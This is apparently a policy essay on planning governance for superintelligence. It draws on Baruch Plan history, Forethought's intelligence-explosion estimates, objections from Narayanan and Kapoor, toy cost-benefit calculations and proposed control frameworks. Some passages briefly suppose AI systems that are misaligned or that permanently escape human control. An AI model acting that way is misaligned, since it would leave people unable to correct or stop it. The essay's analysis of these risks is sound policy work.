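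National institutions can appear much faster. Congress received its first bill on the domestic control of atomic energy in October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, and the United States had an Atomic Energy Act by the following August. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which examines this period for lessons that might apply to AI, finds that when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and world affairs seem to be in crisis, governments may seriously consider proposals that would normally look naive or extreme. An AI disaster might shorten lead times in the same way. This argument for planning early is therefore strong for treaties between rival powers and weaker for a national regulator, which a frightened legislature might create within a year.

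### What happened to the Baruch Plan

People thought about controlling the atomic bomb before it existed. The physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, almost a year before the first test. He urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating international control, but neither leader took up the idea.

The United States did not produce a detailed plan until March 1946. A small group of consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote it in about two months. They didn't think inspections would be enough, so they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every nuclear activity with military uses. The financier Bernard Baruch revised the plan and presented it to the United Nations on June 14. He added guaranteed punishment for violators, which no member of the Security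 Council could veto.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed banning nuclear weapons first and adding measures to ensure compliance only afterwards. Neither side seemed willing to change its position over the next six months, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none on December 31, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

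Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would probably have been enough. Joseph Stalin was committed to building a bomb. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviets like a threat to their security. The order of the steps was also unfair, because Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that the plan required them to show both at once.

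American officials also thought they could wait. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Two senior science advisers had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, which was much closer to the truth.

Drafting was the quick part, so starting it a few months earlier would have changed little. An early plan has to give every side, including the one that is ahead, a reason to accept each step. We can't know whether talks in 1944 would have gone better, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn against drawing much from the outcome of a single case. They also give reasons AI may be harder to control than the bomb. Private companies build it, outsiders can't detect its development as easily as a nuclear test, and more of it may always bring a military advantage. By contrast, a country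 that can reliably retaliate gains much less from additional nuclear weapons.

### Decisions may come too fast

The research group Forethought argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Its estimate has four steps:

1. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The research effort that AI could supply grows at least 25-fold a year, so total effort will rise sharply once AI matches the human contribution.
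2. Allowing for diminishing returns, and for extra researchers partly duplicating each other's work, a century of progress in a decade would need about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade.
3. Experiments, laboratories and equipment would also hold research back. To allow for these, Forethought rounds the requirement up to 1,000 and multiplies it by ten, giving 10,000.
4. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows only fivefold a year after matching humans. Over ten years, that is a factor of about 10 million, or 1,000 times the requirement.

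Faster change is dangerous because people wouldn't think, negotiate or learn any faster. If they did, the same history would happen sooner. Forethought illustrates this by imagining the century after 1925 squeezed into ten years. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the project to build it begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a deadline of even 24 hours would have led to a much riskier decision.

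The estimate is less alarming than it sounds because it averages across fields. Forethought expects the fastest progress in areas such as mathematics and computer science, and says the total could reach a century's worth even with no progress in medicine. A century of mathematics in a decade would require few decisions from most governments. New weapons, factories and spacecraft would require many more, but people have to build and test them. Forethought expects robots to speed up that work too, which is a further assumption. The acceleration measured so far is also much smaller. METR estimated a doubled pace at Anthropic, which is far below a tenfold speed-up across science.

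A smaller speed-up would still cause trouble for treaties. At three times today's pace of research, the 15 years between the start of the autonomous weapons talks and their new deadline would bring as much technical change as 45 years at the current pace. AI advisers could help officials understand events more quickly, but legislatures would still have to debate and vote. Bostrom and colleagues want governments to be able to change constitutions and impose global arrangements much faster than they now negotiate treaties. Somebody would have to create that power in advance, and whoever held it could abuse it.

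### Agreement is easier before anyone has won

John Rawls asked what principles people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Bostrom and colleagues argue that people are behind a real veil of this kind, since nobody is sure who will build superintelligence, where or when, so sharing the gains would be a form of insurance. Most people gain less from each extra dollar as they get richer, so they should usually prefer a guaranteed share to a gamble on everything. The same applies to power, since most people would rather be certain of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

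Forethought suggests that, before either has superintelligence, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one of them had superintelligence, it would no longer have this reason to share.

An example shows how the room for a deal shrinks. Suppose two countries are in a race where the winner takes everything, and each values a share of the total by its square root, so a quarter is worth half as much as the whole. A country with an even chance of winning would accept any guaranteed share above a quarter. More generally, a country whose chance of winning is *p* would accept any guaranteed share above *p*².

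| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the rival would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98% | Almost nothing | 2% |

A deal remains possible until late in the race, but the terms get steadily worse for the country that is behind. The table assumes that both countries agree about the odds. If each thought it had an 80% chance of winning, each would demand a share of at least 64%, and no division could satisfy both. So uncertainty helps only if leaders admit to it. In 1946, for example, American officials were much too confident about how long they would stay ahead.

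Enforcement is a bigger difficulty. Ordinary insurance works because a court can make the insurer pay, but a country with a decisive advantage could break its promise. Forethought accepts that making such promises credible is very hard and suggests that AI might help, perhaps through automated armies that verifiably obey a treaty, though nobody has built these yet. The veil is more useful for deals in which each side gets something before the race ends, because these don't depend on the winner keeping its word.

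Early planning is also more useful within a country, where courts and elections already exist. Today, almost all Americans might support rules to stop a small group from using AI to seize the government. Some may change their minds once they see that they could belong to that group.

### Some outcomes may be permanent

Governments usually learn by trial and error, passing a law and amending it when they find out what is wrong with it. This doesn't work if a mistake leads to human extinction or to lock-in, where a decision or a distribution of power becomes very hard to reverse. If such outcomes are possible and earlier action could make them less likely, governments shouldn't wait to learn from the first failure.

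Forethought describes several routes to lock-in. A dictator's automated army and civil service might never refuse orders or change sides, whereas human soldiers and officials can. A regime could also keep making exact copies of AI systems that share its values for as long as it lasted. A country with a temporary lead could claim resources in space and use them to keep its advantage. Russia expanded its territory about fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and that land is still a large part of its power.

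It is hard to know in advance what will be permanent. The nuclear build-up could reasonably have seemed irreversible in 1959, when the number of bombs had grown to more than 10,000 from fewer than 20 in 1947. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia dismantled most of their warheads, though both kept enough to destroy each other. Extinction is permanent. The claim that an automated dictatorship would be permanent is plausible but untested, and such a regime could still split at the top or lose a war.

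Early rules can also last a long time. Forethought notes that the last significant international agreement on outer space had remained in effect almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. This durability is useful if the rules are good, but it makes early mistakes more harmful. A measure that prevents one permanent outcome may also make another more likely. For example, merging all advanced AI development into a single project could reduce racing but would concentrate power. The risk of permanence therefore most strongly supports measures that keep options open. Forethought gives the example of a temporary agreement not to send missions to settle other star systems, which would give people time to decide how to share them.

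### Some problems arrive before help does

A sceptic could accept all this and still see no reason to work on anything except alignment, since other preparations won't matter if superintelligence is badly misaligned, and people can ask an aligned superintelligence to solve the remaining problems. Forethought agrees that some problems are best left until then. For example, AI may soon make a chemist's search for new drugs by hand redundant.

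Waiting for superintelligence to solve a problem fails when the problem comes first. Someone might use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or an AI company, and might then own a later superintelligence. AI might also help terrorists make a biological weapon before it could help much with defence. Even perfect advice might then come too late, because people would still have to manufacture protective equipment and install germ-killing ultraviolet lights in buildings.

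Other problems will arise later, but the chance to deal with them comes early. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in their posts for years, so those who take office before superintelligence arrives may still be in charge when it does. Machine-learning researchers can influence AI companies by refusing to work for the reckless ones, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

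This argument depends on guesses about the order of events. It also compares present-day people with a future superintelligence, although AI systems built in between could help too. If each generation of AI can deal with the problems it creates, early preparation will matter less. That may hold for software, where a defender can release a fix within hours, but it is less likely for anything that requires construction, trained staff or a rival government's consent.

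Such guesses are a poor basis for expensive work on one predicted problem. Forethought itself sees limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which it expects to come late. It prefers measures that would improve many kinds of decisions, including those about problems nobody has thought of.

### Preparing early without binding early

How much an early start helps depends on when superintelligence arrives, how long it takes to build an institution, and how much warning there is. In this illustration, which is not a forecast, superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving in 3 years, a 40% chance of arriving in 8 years and a 30% chance of arriving in 20 years. Building an institution takes 6 years, and clear warning comes 2 years before superintelligence does.

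If governments start now, the institution is ready in year 6. That is too late if superintelligence arrives in year 3 but early enough in the other two cases:

0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7

Suppose superintelligence arrives in year 3, 8 or 20, a warning comes two years before it, and planning takes six years. Planners who wait for the warning finish in year 7, 12 or 24, four years late each time. Waiting fails even in the 20-year case, when there was plenty of time to plan.

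Now suppose that preparation reduces the work left after the warning from 6 years to 2. Governments could draft the treaty, train inspectors and test their equipment now, but leave the binding decisions until the evidence is clear. They would still have enough time to act, as long as the preparation is finished when the warning comes.

| Strategy | Arrival in 3 years | Arrival in 8 years | Arrival in 20 years | Chance of being in time |
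|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the institution now | Late | In time | In time | 70% |
| Do nothing until the warning | Late | Late | Late | 0% |
| Prepare for 1 year, commit at the warning | In time | In time | In time | 100% |
| Prepare for 4 years, commit at the warning | Late | In time | In time | 70% |

Even the slow version of preparation works as well as building the institution immediately, and it binds nobody before the warning. This makes the usual choice between acting now and waiting for evidence less stark, because a government can do the slow work first and decide later whether to use it.

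However, the strategy has almost no margin for error. If governments spent six months arguing about whether the warning was real, they would miss the deadline in every case. METR and Anthropic have already had a similar disagreement, about whether a model might have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Forethought suggests agreeing on a trigger beforehand, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers.

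Preparation must also shorten the slowest step. The United States took about five months to go from forming a committee to presenting the Baruch Plan, but it never won Soviet agreement, so having a draft ready would have saved a few months at most. Governments would have to settle some of the bargaining in advance, perhaps by agreeing that certain duties begin automatically when the trigger is reached. But an automatic duty is already a commitment, even if it is conditional, so the difference between preparing and making a binding commitment is partly one of degree, as Forethought's list of steps possible now illustrates.

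| Step | How far it commits anyone |
|---|---|
| Build AI tools that check arguments, make forecasts and advise officials | Hardly at all |
| Let public servants use the best models, and train them to do so | Hardly at all |
| Study possible laws on digital minds and on property in space | Not until governments adopt them |
| Teach decision-makers what an intelligence explosion could involve | Hardly at all |
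| Decide what an AI should do if, for example, a president's order may conflict with the constitution | Partly, once developers train models to follow the answer |
| Help more responsible people to lead governments and AI companies | For years, once they are in office |
| Spread data centres and chip production across democratic countries | Heavily, because they are expensive and hard to move |

Forethought argues that much preparation costs little if the intelligence explosion never comes, and compares it to buying home insurance before there is any sign of fire. The argument is fair for tools, training and research, but less convincing for moving chip factories, which would be very expensive even if the protection were never needed.

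One of Forethought's suggestions is that developers might start the intelligence explosion earlier by improving algorithms faster now, which would leave fewer improvements for later and slow the fastest period. Institutions would then face less sudden change, but the plan could do direct harm if it only made superintelligence arrive sooner, because they would have less time to prepare. In the illustration, if every arrival date moved three years closer, the chance that an institution begun today is ready in time would fall from 70% to 30%.

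## Is it too early to plan?

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at China's Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People might have that problem one day, but nobody had landed on the planet yet, so he saw no productive way to work on it. That was a fair view of AI in 2015, but researchers now have plenty to study, including AI's results in mathematics and the attack on Hugging Face. The objections to early planning that remain persuasive don't assume that superintelligence is far off.

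### Nobody can write rules for an unknown design

A rule has to apply to something, such as a kind of system, a test result or a company with a legal duty. Superintelligence might be one model, millions of cooperating copies, or the product of a method nobody has invented. It might need the world's largest data centres or, if someone finds a much better learning algorithm, an ordinary one. Anyone who writes detailed rules for it now has to guess what they will apply to. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw a comparison with the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but it would have been futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

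Wrong guesses also do harm, because laws can lock in categories that later become outdated. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a law might class all AI in insurance as high-risk, although some of it makes decisions about people and some only reads scanned text. A law that distinguished only between fully automated decisions and all others would discourage companies from trying new kinds of oversight in between. These mistakes concern AI that already exists, and rules for a system nobody has seen would probably contain more of them.

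This is half of the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can steer it easily but don't understand it well enough to know where it needs steering. By the time they understand its effects, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing course is slow and expensive. A growing city in 1900 could have chosen almost any layout, but nobody knew what cars would do to it. By 1960 the traffic problem was obvious, but people had already built their homes and workplaces around the roads.

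Both sceptics and supporters of early planning can cite the Collingridge dilemma, sceptics as a reason to wait for better information and supporters as a reason to act while change is still easy. Shen (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because it changes quickly, is opaque, spreads across many industries and can cause cascading failures. Its rapid change and opacity make early rules more likely to be wrong, and later rules are harder to impose once AI is widely used.

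Collingridge's own answer was trial and error. He wanted decisions to stay decentralised, designs to stay flexible and mistakes to do little damage, so that people could learn quickly. He also wanted technology to advance in steps small enough for people to learn from each one. A sceptic would welcome the flexibility, but the call for small steps supports those who want to limit the speed of AI development.

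In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock give the best reply to this objection. They argue that governments can prepare to regulate before deciding what the rules should be. Almost none of the preparation they propose depends on how a superintelligence would work. Governments would protect whistleblowers, share information with allies, learn to test models before release, and require developers to report on their most capable systems. They would also put key definitions in regulations that officials can update rather than in statutes that only a legislature can change.

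Winter and Bullock say that these measures would place only negligible burdens on companies, which seems optimistic because their list includes mandatory government testing that could delay a product. Preparation could also be misdirected. If superintelligence needed little computing power, inspectors trained to monitor giant data centres would be looking in the wrong place. The objection therefore holds against detailed technical rules, such as a required method of alignment, but not against developing the ability to inspect developers and respond to the findings.

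### Superintelligence may not come, or its effects may be slow

*AI as Normal Technology* is the most developed case against planning around superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think it is a tool people can keep under control, and that its effects will depend on how people and organisations adopt it. They expect those effects to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

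Their argument separates four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people decide to use the products, and organisations change how they work to get the full benefit. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Factories had access to electricity for nearly 40 years before it showed up in productivity statistics, because owners first had to redesign buildings around production lines and learn to organise workers differently. Learning is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers couldn't let them practise freely on public roads. The argument would hold however fast AI methods improved.

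Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the usual idea of superintelligence. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have gained mainly through tools. Modern humans would look superintelligent to people who lived before technology, though our brains are much like theirs. They see AI as another such tool, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people using AI. They argue that policy should keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power, and they think ordinary safeguards can do this. For example, a company wouldn't let a system make important decisions until it had proved reliable at minor ones.

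In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They don't count nuclear war as speculative, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen. They don't think anyone can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, so they want policies that do some good, or at least no harm, even if the assumptions behind those policies prove wrong.

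Kapoor and Narayanan prefer a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm wherever it comes from. In a follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they write that governments could, for example, pay experts to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, screen orders for synthetic biology more carefully, and track access to dangerous materials. Software tools that anyone could download have long been better than unaided humans at finding security flaws. These tools became a standard part of defence because defenders used them too, and had better access to the systems they were testing.

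The view had developed by November 2026, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They said they expected AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to want early warnings of it. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

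Kapoor and colleagues still expect people and organisations to set the pace of social change, but they don't want to leave existing institutions as they are. If clinical trials slow down new medicines, for instance, they would ask how to make trials faster rather than accept the delay. They describe alignment as one defence among many and want resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence, to become central.

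The main reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (mid-2025), argues that the keenest adopters determine how quickly AI has an impact, not the most cautious ones. Hospitals were slow to buy specialised prediction software, but one study found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. AI companies, governments and armed forces are the users that matter most in the group's forecasts. An AI company can use its latest model the day it is finished, so slow adoption elsewhere does little to delay an intelligence explosion inside the company.

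Even cautious industries may adopt AI too quickly. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks. Infrastructure is a high-stakes setting of the sort where Narayanan and Kapoor expected safety concerns to hold AI back. Slow adoption also offers no protection against criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without first having to change an organisation, which is why their argument about misuse relies on better defences.

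The distinction between speculative and other risks doesn't justify waiting either. The AI Futures Project points out that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. In early March 2020, some commentators thought a global pandemic was too speculative to worry about because it required several unproven assumptions, and they were wrong within weeks. The asteroid example is reassuring only because astronomers had seven years to finish measuring, and there might be no decisive evidence about superintelligence until it arrives.

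Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that most of the economy will change more slowly than AI companies predict, which makes plans for, say, a world without work somewhat less urgent. Their argument is much weaker when applied to the companies building the systems. The camps are also closer than their papers' titles suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience requires laws, funding and cooperation between agencies, and complain that the American government has been bad at all three. A government that wants resilient hospitals and laboratories before dangerous AI is widely available has to start early too.

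### Planning draws attention from present harms

Legislators have limited time, and governments employ few people who understand AI. Planning for a hypothetical system leaves them less time to address discrimination, surveillance, job losses and the decline of the free press. These harms have victims who can describe what happened to them, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, such harms matter far more than catastrophic risks. Talk of the distant future can also suit companies that want to avoid rules on the products they sell now.

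Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* makes a similar complaint about AGI, calling it an ill-defined thought exercise that distracts from achievable near-term goals. It cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% of respondents preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. The subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the Journal of Cyber Policy, calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance".

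The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because it was about what researchers should build. Someone who would rather not pursue AGI directly could still want strict rules for the companies that do.

The AI Futures Project replies that present harms already got most of the attention. It estimated in 2025 that papers on topics like bias and fairness outnumbered papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences. Most of the AI bills in American state legislatures concerned bias, privacy and sexual images of children, and by the group's count no bill on catastrophic misalignment had become law. That count is out of date now that California and New York have laws on frontier AI, and conference papers are a poor guide to how legislators spend their time.

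A better reply is that the two agendas share many of their first steps. Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project all support transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. An official who learns to examine a model for hidden dangers can probably also examine it for discrimination. The objection holds against proposals that offer rules for future systems as a substitute for rules on present ones, as OpenAI's did in 2023. It also gives planners a reason to begin with measures that serve both purposes, though not a reason to do nothing.

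### Early rules may entrench companies or concentrate power

Compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones, so licences and audits can protect the companies that are already ahead. Rules against superintelligence tend to go further, since they aim to limit the most powerful AI to a few organizations. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation and think it makes society more fragile. If thousands of products depend on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees can study those models closely.

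The state also gains power, and may keep needing more. The techniques for building AI are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan think rival countries can match the best models within months. OpenAI estimated in November 2025 that the cost of a given level of AI ability had been falling about fortyfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,600 today would cost $1 in two years. A government that wanted to keep such abilities scarce might start by restricting a few companies, then ban models that anyone can download, and eventually control what researchers may publish. Nuclear controls were helped by a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, but still required decades of diplomacy and occasional military confrontation.

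Governments have overreached like this before. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Legislators later narrowed the bill to cover only people who knowingly helped with a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that supporters of extraordinary measures should say in advance where they would stop.

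In partial answer to this, the AI Futures Project expects large companies to reach dangerous levels of ability well before open-source projects do, so rules could apply only to those companies. It also doubts that wide distribution always makes society more resilient. A government trying to cut off a terrorist group's money would find it easier to deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Giving many people defensive AI would not help if their systems were misaligned too.

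A lack of rules could also concentrate power, because the first company or country to build superintelligence might gain more of it than any regulator would have. But a powerful regulator could be dangerous too. A reader commenting on an article in Persuasion observed that attempts to abolish ultimate power often recreate it somewhere else. Preventing anyone from obtaining superintelligence, the reader wrote, requires an institution with the authority to decide what counts as superintelligence and who is breaking the rules.

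The table, which mostly follows Narayanan and Kapoor, shows why compromise is difficult. Some measures help whichever view of AI's future is correct, but others help if one view is correct and do harm if the other is.

| Measure | If AI is a normal technology | If superintelligence is coming |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps |
| Stronger defences for software, hospitals and laboratories | Helps | Helps, but may not be enough |
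| More competition and freely available models | Helps, by spreading defensive tools and limiting market power | May put dangerous systems beyond anyone's control |
| Licences for developers and bans on freely available models | Harms, by concentrating the market and creating single points of failure | May help to contain the danger |

This objection is the hardest to answer. Careful design can reduce the danger, for example by limiting duties to the largest developers, providing prompt court review and making emergency powers expire unless a legislature renews them. But any rule strong enough to stop a determined company or state could also be abused. Planners should therefore start with the top half of the table and demand much better evidence before they move to the bottom row.

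### Later planners will know more

Someone who waits until 2030 to plan will have seen four more years of AI development and may have AI advisers better than any expert alive today. A plan written now might need so many corrections that starting afresh later would be quicker. Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument about whatever follows the advanced AI they describe, since people living in that world will be better placed to anticipate what comes next. Amodei thinks an AI safety law written in 2023 could easily have missed the real dangers, which gives the argument some support.

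However, waiting won't produce much of this knowledge unless somebody collects it. Companies hold most of the important evidence, and Anthropic redacted much of the material about its own research that METR found informative. A government without reporting rules or testing staff could wait four years and learn only what companies chose to publish.

Later planners may also have less power to use what they know, which is the other half of the Collingridge dilemma. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, describe how far regulators have already fallen behind. In 2023 the British government committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, which they say is less than major AI companies spend in a week. The digital industry's reported spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in the four years to 2025. If these trends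 continue, officials in 2030 will understand superintelligence better but face richer companies and voters who rely more heavily on those companies' products.

Any AI advisers would probably come from the companies being regulated, and a government with no experience of testing models would struggle to tell good advice from bad. The objection to early planning is right about the content of rules, which governments should leave open where they can. But later planners will need trained staff, access to evidence and legal authority to benefit from knowing more.

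### Governments act only after a crisis

Experts understood the risks of nuclear accidents and fragile banks for years, but governments did little until something went badly wrong. Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the London policy institute Chatham House in March 2026, give several examples:

- The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked.
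- The financial crisis of 2007–08 produced the Financial Stability Board and new international rules for banks, known as Basel III.
- The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 led countries to strengthen their cybersecurity authorities.

Some critics of early planning think AI governance has reached a deadlock. The United States sees no reason to let an international agreement constrain companies it could regulate at home, and China can't accept outsiders inspecting confidential models. Smaller powers want access to the technology more than they want to restrict it, and international bodies can't force anyone to comply. On this view, better summits won't help, and people who draft treaties now are wasting their time.

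Wilkinson and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their own evidence. A crisis briefly weakens political resistance, and governments then use whatever is available. The response works best where institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. Without these, governments still act but may act badly, and Wilkinson and colleagues treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. Chatham House adds that crises tend to activate existing mechanisms and rarely create new ones.

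The paper therefore recommends preparing for a crisis. Diplomats would draft treaties in modules that governments could adopt quickly, with red lines agreed in advance. National AI safety institutes would get formal powers to respond to emergencies, on conditions set beforehand and subject to democratic control. Engineers would develop ways to shut models down, and rival governments would keep private channels open, as Washington and Moscow did during the Cold War.

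Governments sometimes act before a disaster. Glenn, in an essay for the Club of Rome, argues that shared fear of a nuclear arms race led countries to manage it by agreement, and expects fear of an AGI race to do the same. The example is only partly encouraging, because everyone involved remembered Hiroshima. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests a way to make a future loss vivid without suffering it first. The US government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. A dollar figure might persuade a finance ministry that ignores arguments about extinction, though with so little data the figure could be wrong by a very large factor.

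Relying on a crisis to prompt action is risky for superintelligence, because the crisis has to be frightening enough to move governments but mild enough to leave them able to act. Chernobyl met both conditions, but an AI that had permanently escaped human control would not. The Hugging Face attack helped to move Amodei and OpenAI towards slowing down, but nobody can count on another warning that is alarming but manageable. The objection is quite strong as a prediction about treaties, but as advice it favours early work, because a draft has to exist before a crisis for anyone to use it.

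### What would a badly designed institution cost?

Most of these objections are about the cost of getting things wrong, which the earlier illustration of lead times left out. Suppose an institution is worth 100 if it is well designed and ready in time. If governments start now, it has a 0.7 chance of being ready, and building it costs 5. There is a probability *q* that the design is bad. A bad institution does no good and causes 40 of harm, whether or not it is ready in time. The numbers are invented, but they show what the disagreement depends on. Starting now is better than never starting if:

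70(1 − *q*) > 5 + 40*q*

This simplifies to 65 > 110*q*, so starting is worthwhile if *q* is below about 0.59. On these figures, a government could be right to start even if it thought its design was more likely to fail than not.

The objections affect different parts of the calculation. The table changes one number at a time and shows how confident a government would then have to be in the design.

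| Objection | What it changes | Example | Starting now pays if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The design is unknown | Raises *q* | None needed | 0.59 |
| Later planners will know more | Makes *q* higher now than later, so waiting has some value | Waiting is worth 20, not 0 | 0.41 |
| Rules may entrench companies or concentrate power | Raises *q* and the harm | Harm of 80, not 40 | 0.43 |
| Superintelligence may not come | Lowers the expected value of a good institution | Worth 50, not 100 | 0.40 |
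| Planning distracts from present harms | Raises the cost | Cost of 20, not 5 | 0.45 |
| Governments act only after a crisis | Lowers the chance of being ready in time | 0.3, not 0.7 | 0.36 |

If superintelligence comes but its effects are slow, the expected value may stay at 100. Planning could then start later and still be in time, so waiting would be worth more.

No single change rules out an early start, but the objections are stronger together. If a good institution is worth only 50, has a 0.3 chance of being ready and costs 20, the expected benefit is at most 15, so starting would lose money even with a perfect design. A sceptic can therefore reject early planning by combining several moderate objections.

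The result changes again if preparation takes few resources and is easy to reverse. In this example, the sceptic's value of 50 and chance of 0.3 stay the same, but the work takes resources worth 5, and a bad design does only 5 of harm because governments can easily abandon it. Preparation is then worthwhile if *q* is below 0.5. This calculation somewhat favours preparation, since governments would still have to turn it into a working institution, which would take more resources and could fail.

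People who fear extinction will think 100 is far too low a value for a good institution. If the value is 1,000 and nothing else changes, starting early is worthwhile unless *q* is above about 0.94. But an institution powerful enough to prevent extinction might also be able to impose a lasting tyranny. If a bad design could also do 1,000 of harm, the limit falls to about 0.41, lower than in the original example. Higher stakes therefore strengthen the case for starting early only if the institution can't do comparable damage itself.

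## What frameworks have been proposed?

Anyone who wants rules for superintelligence has to decide what triggers them, how to check compliance, and how to respond to violations. The main proposals fall into five kinds, though real plans often combine several. The table gives a simple version of each.

| Framework | What triggers the rules | How others check compliance | What happens on a breach |
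|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | A project passes a threshold of computing power or ability | Inspectors visit, and chips report how much work they do | The agency withholds permission, and governments impose penalties |
| Prohibition until conditions are met | Any attempt to build superintelligence, or any training above a fixed limit | Governments register AI chips and may also monitor research | Sanctions, with sabotage or force as a last resort |
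| Negotiated slowdown | Rivals agree on a pace | Open research and monitoring of chips | The deal ends, or rivals disable the cheat's chips |
| Deterrence | A state believes a rival is close to dominating it through AI | Each state spies on the others | Sabotage |
| Joint international project | Someone tries to do frontier work outside the project | Members watch from inside, and monitor chips elsewhere | Members act together to shut the outside project down |

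### An inspection agency

OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international inspectorate is probably the best-known plan of this kind, but Aguirre's is more detailed. Under his plan, developers would report the computation used for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations, or running at more than 10¹⁸ a second. Licences would get stricter as a system combined more of three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in two would need independent safety audits before release. For a system strong in all three, a regulator would have to approve the developer's safety plan before training began.

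Aguirre's international agency would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear inspectors monitor more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

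Uranium suits inspection because it can be weighed, so if less comes out of a plant than went in, inspectors know some is missing. An AI model has no physical mass, and a thief can copy it without removing the original. Inspectors also can't tell what a model can do by looking at its file.

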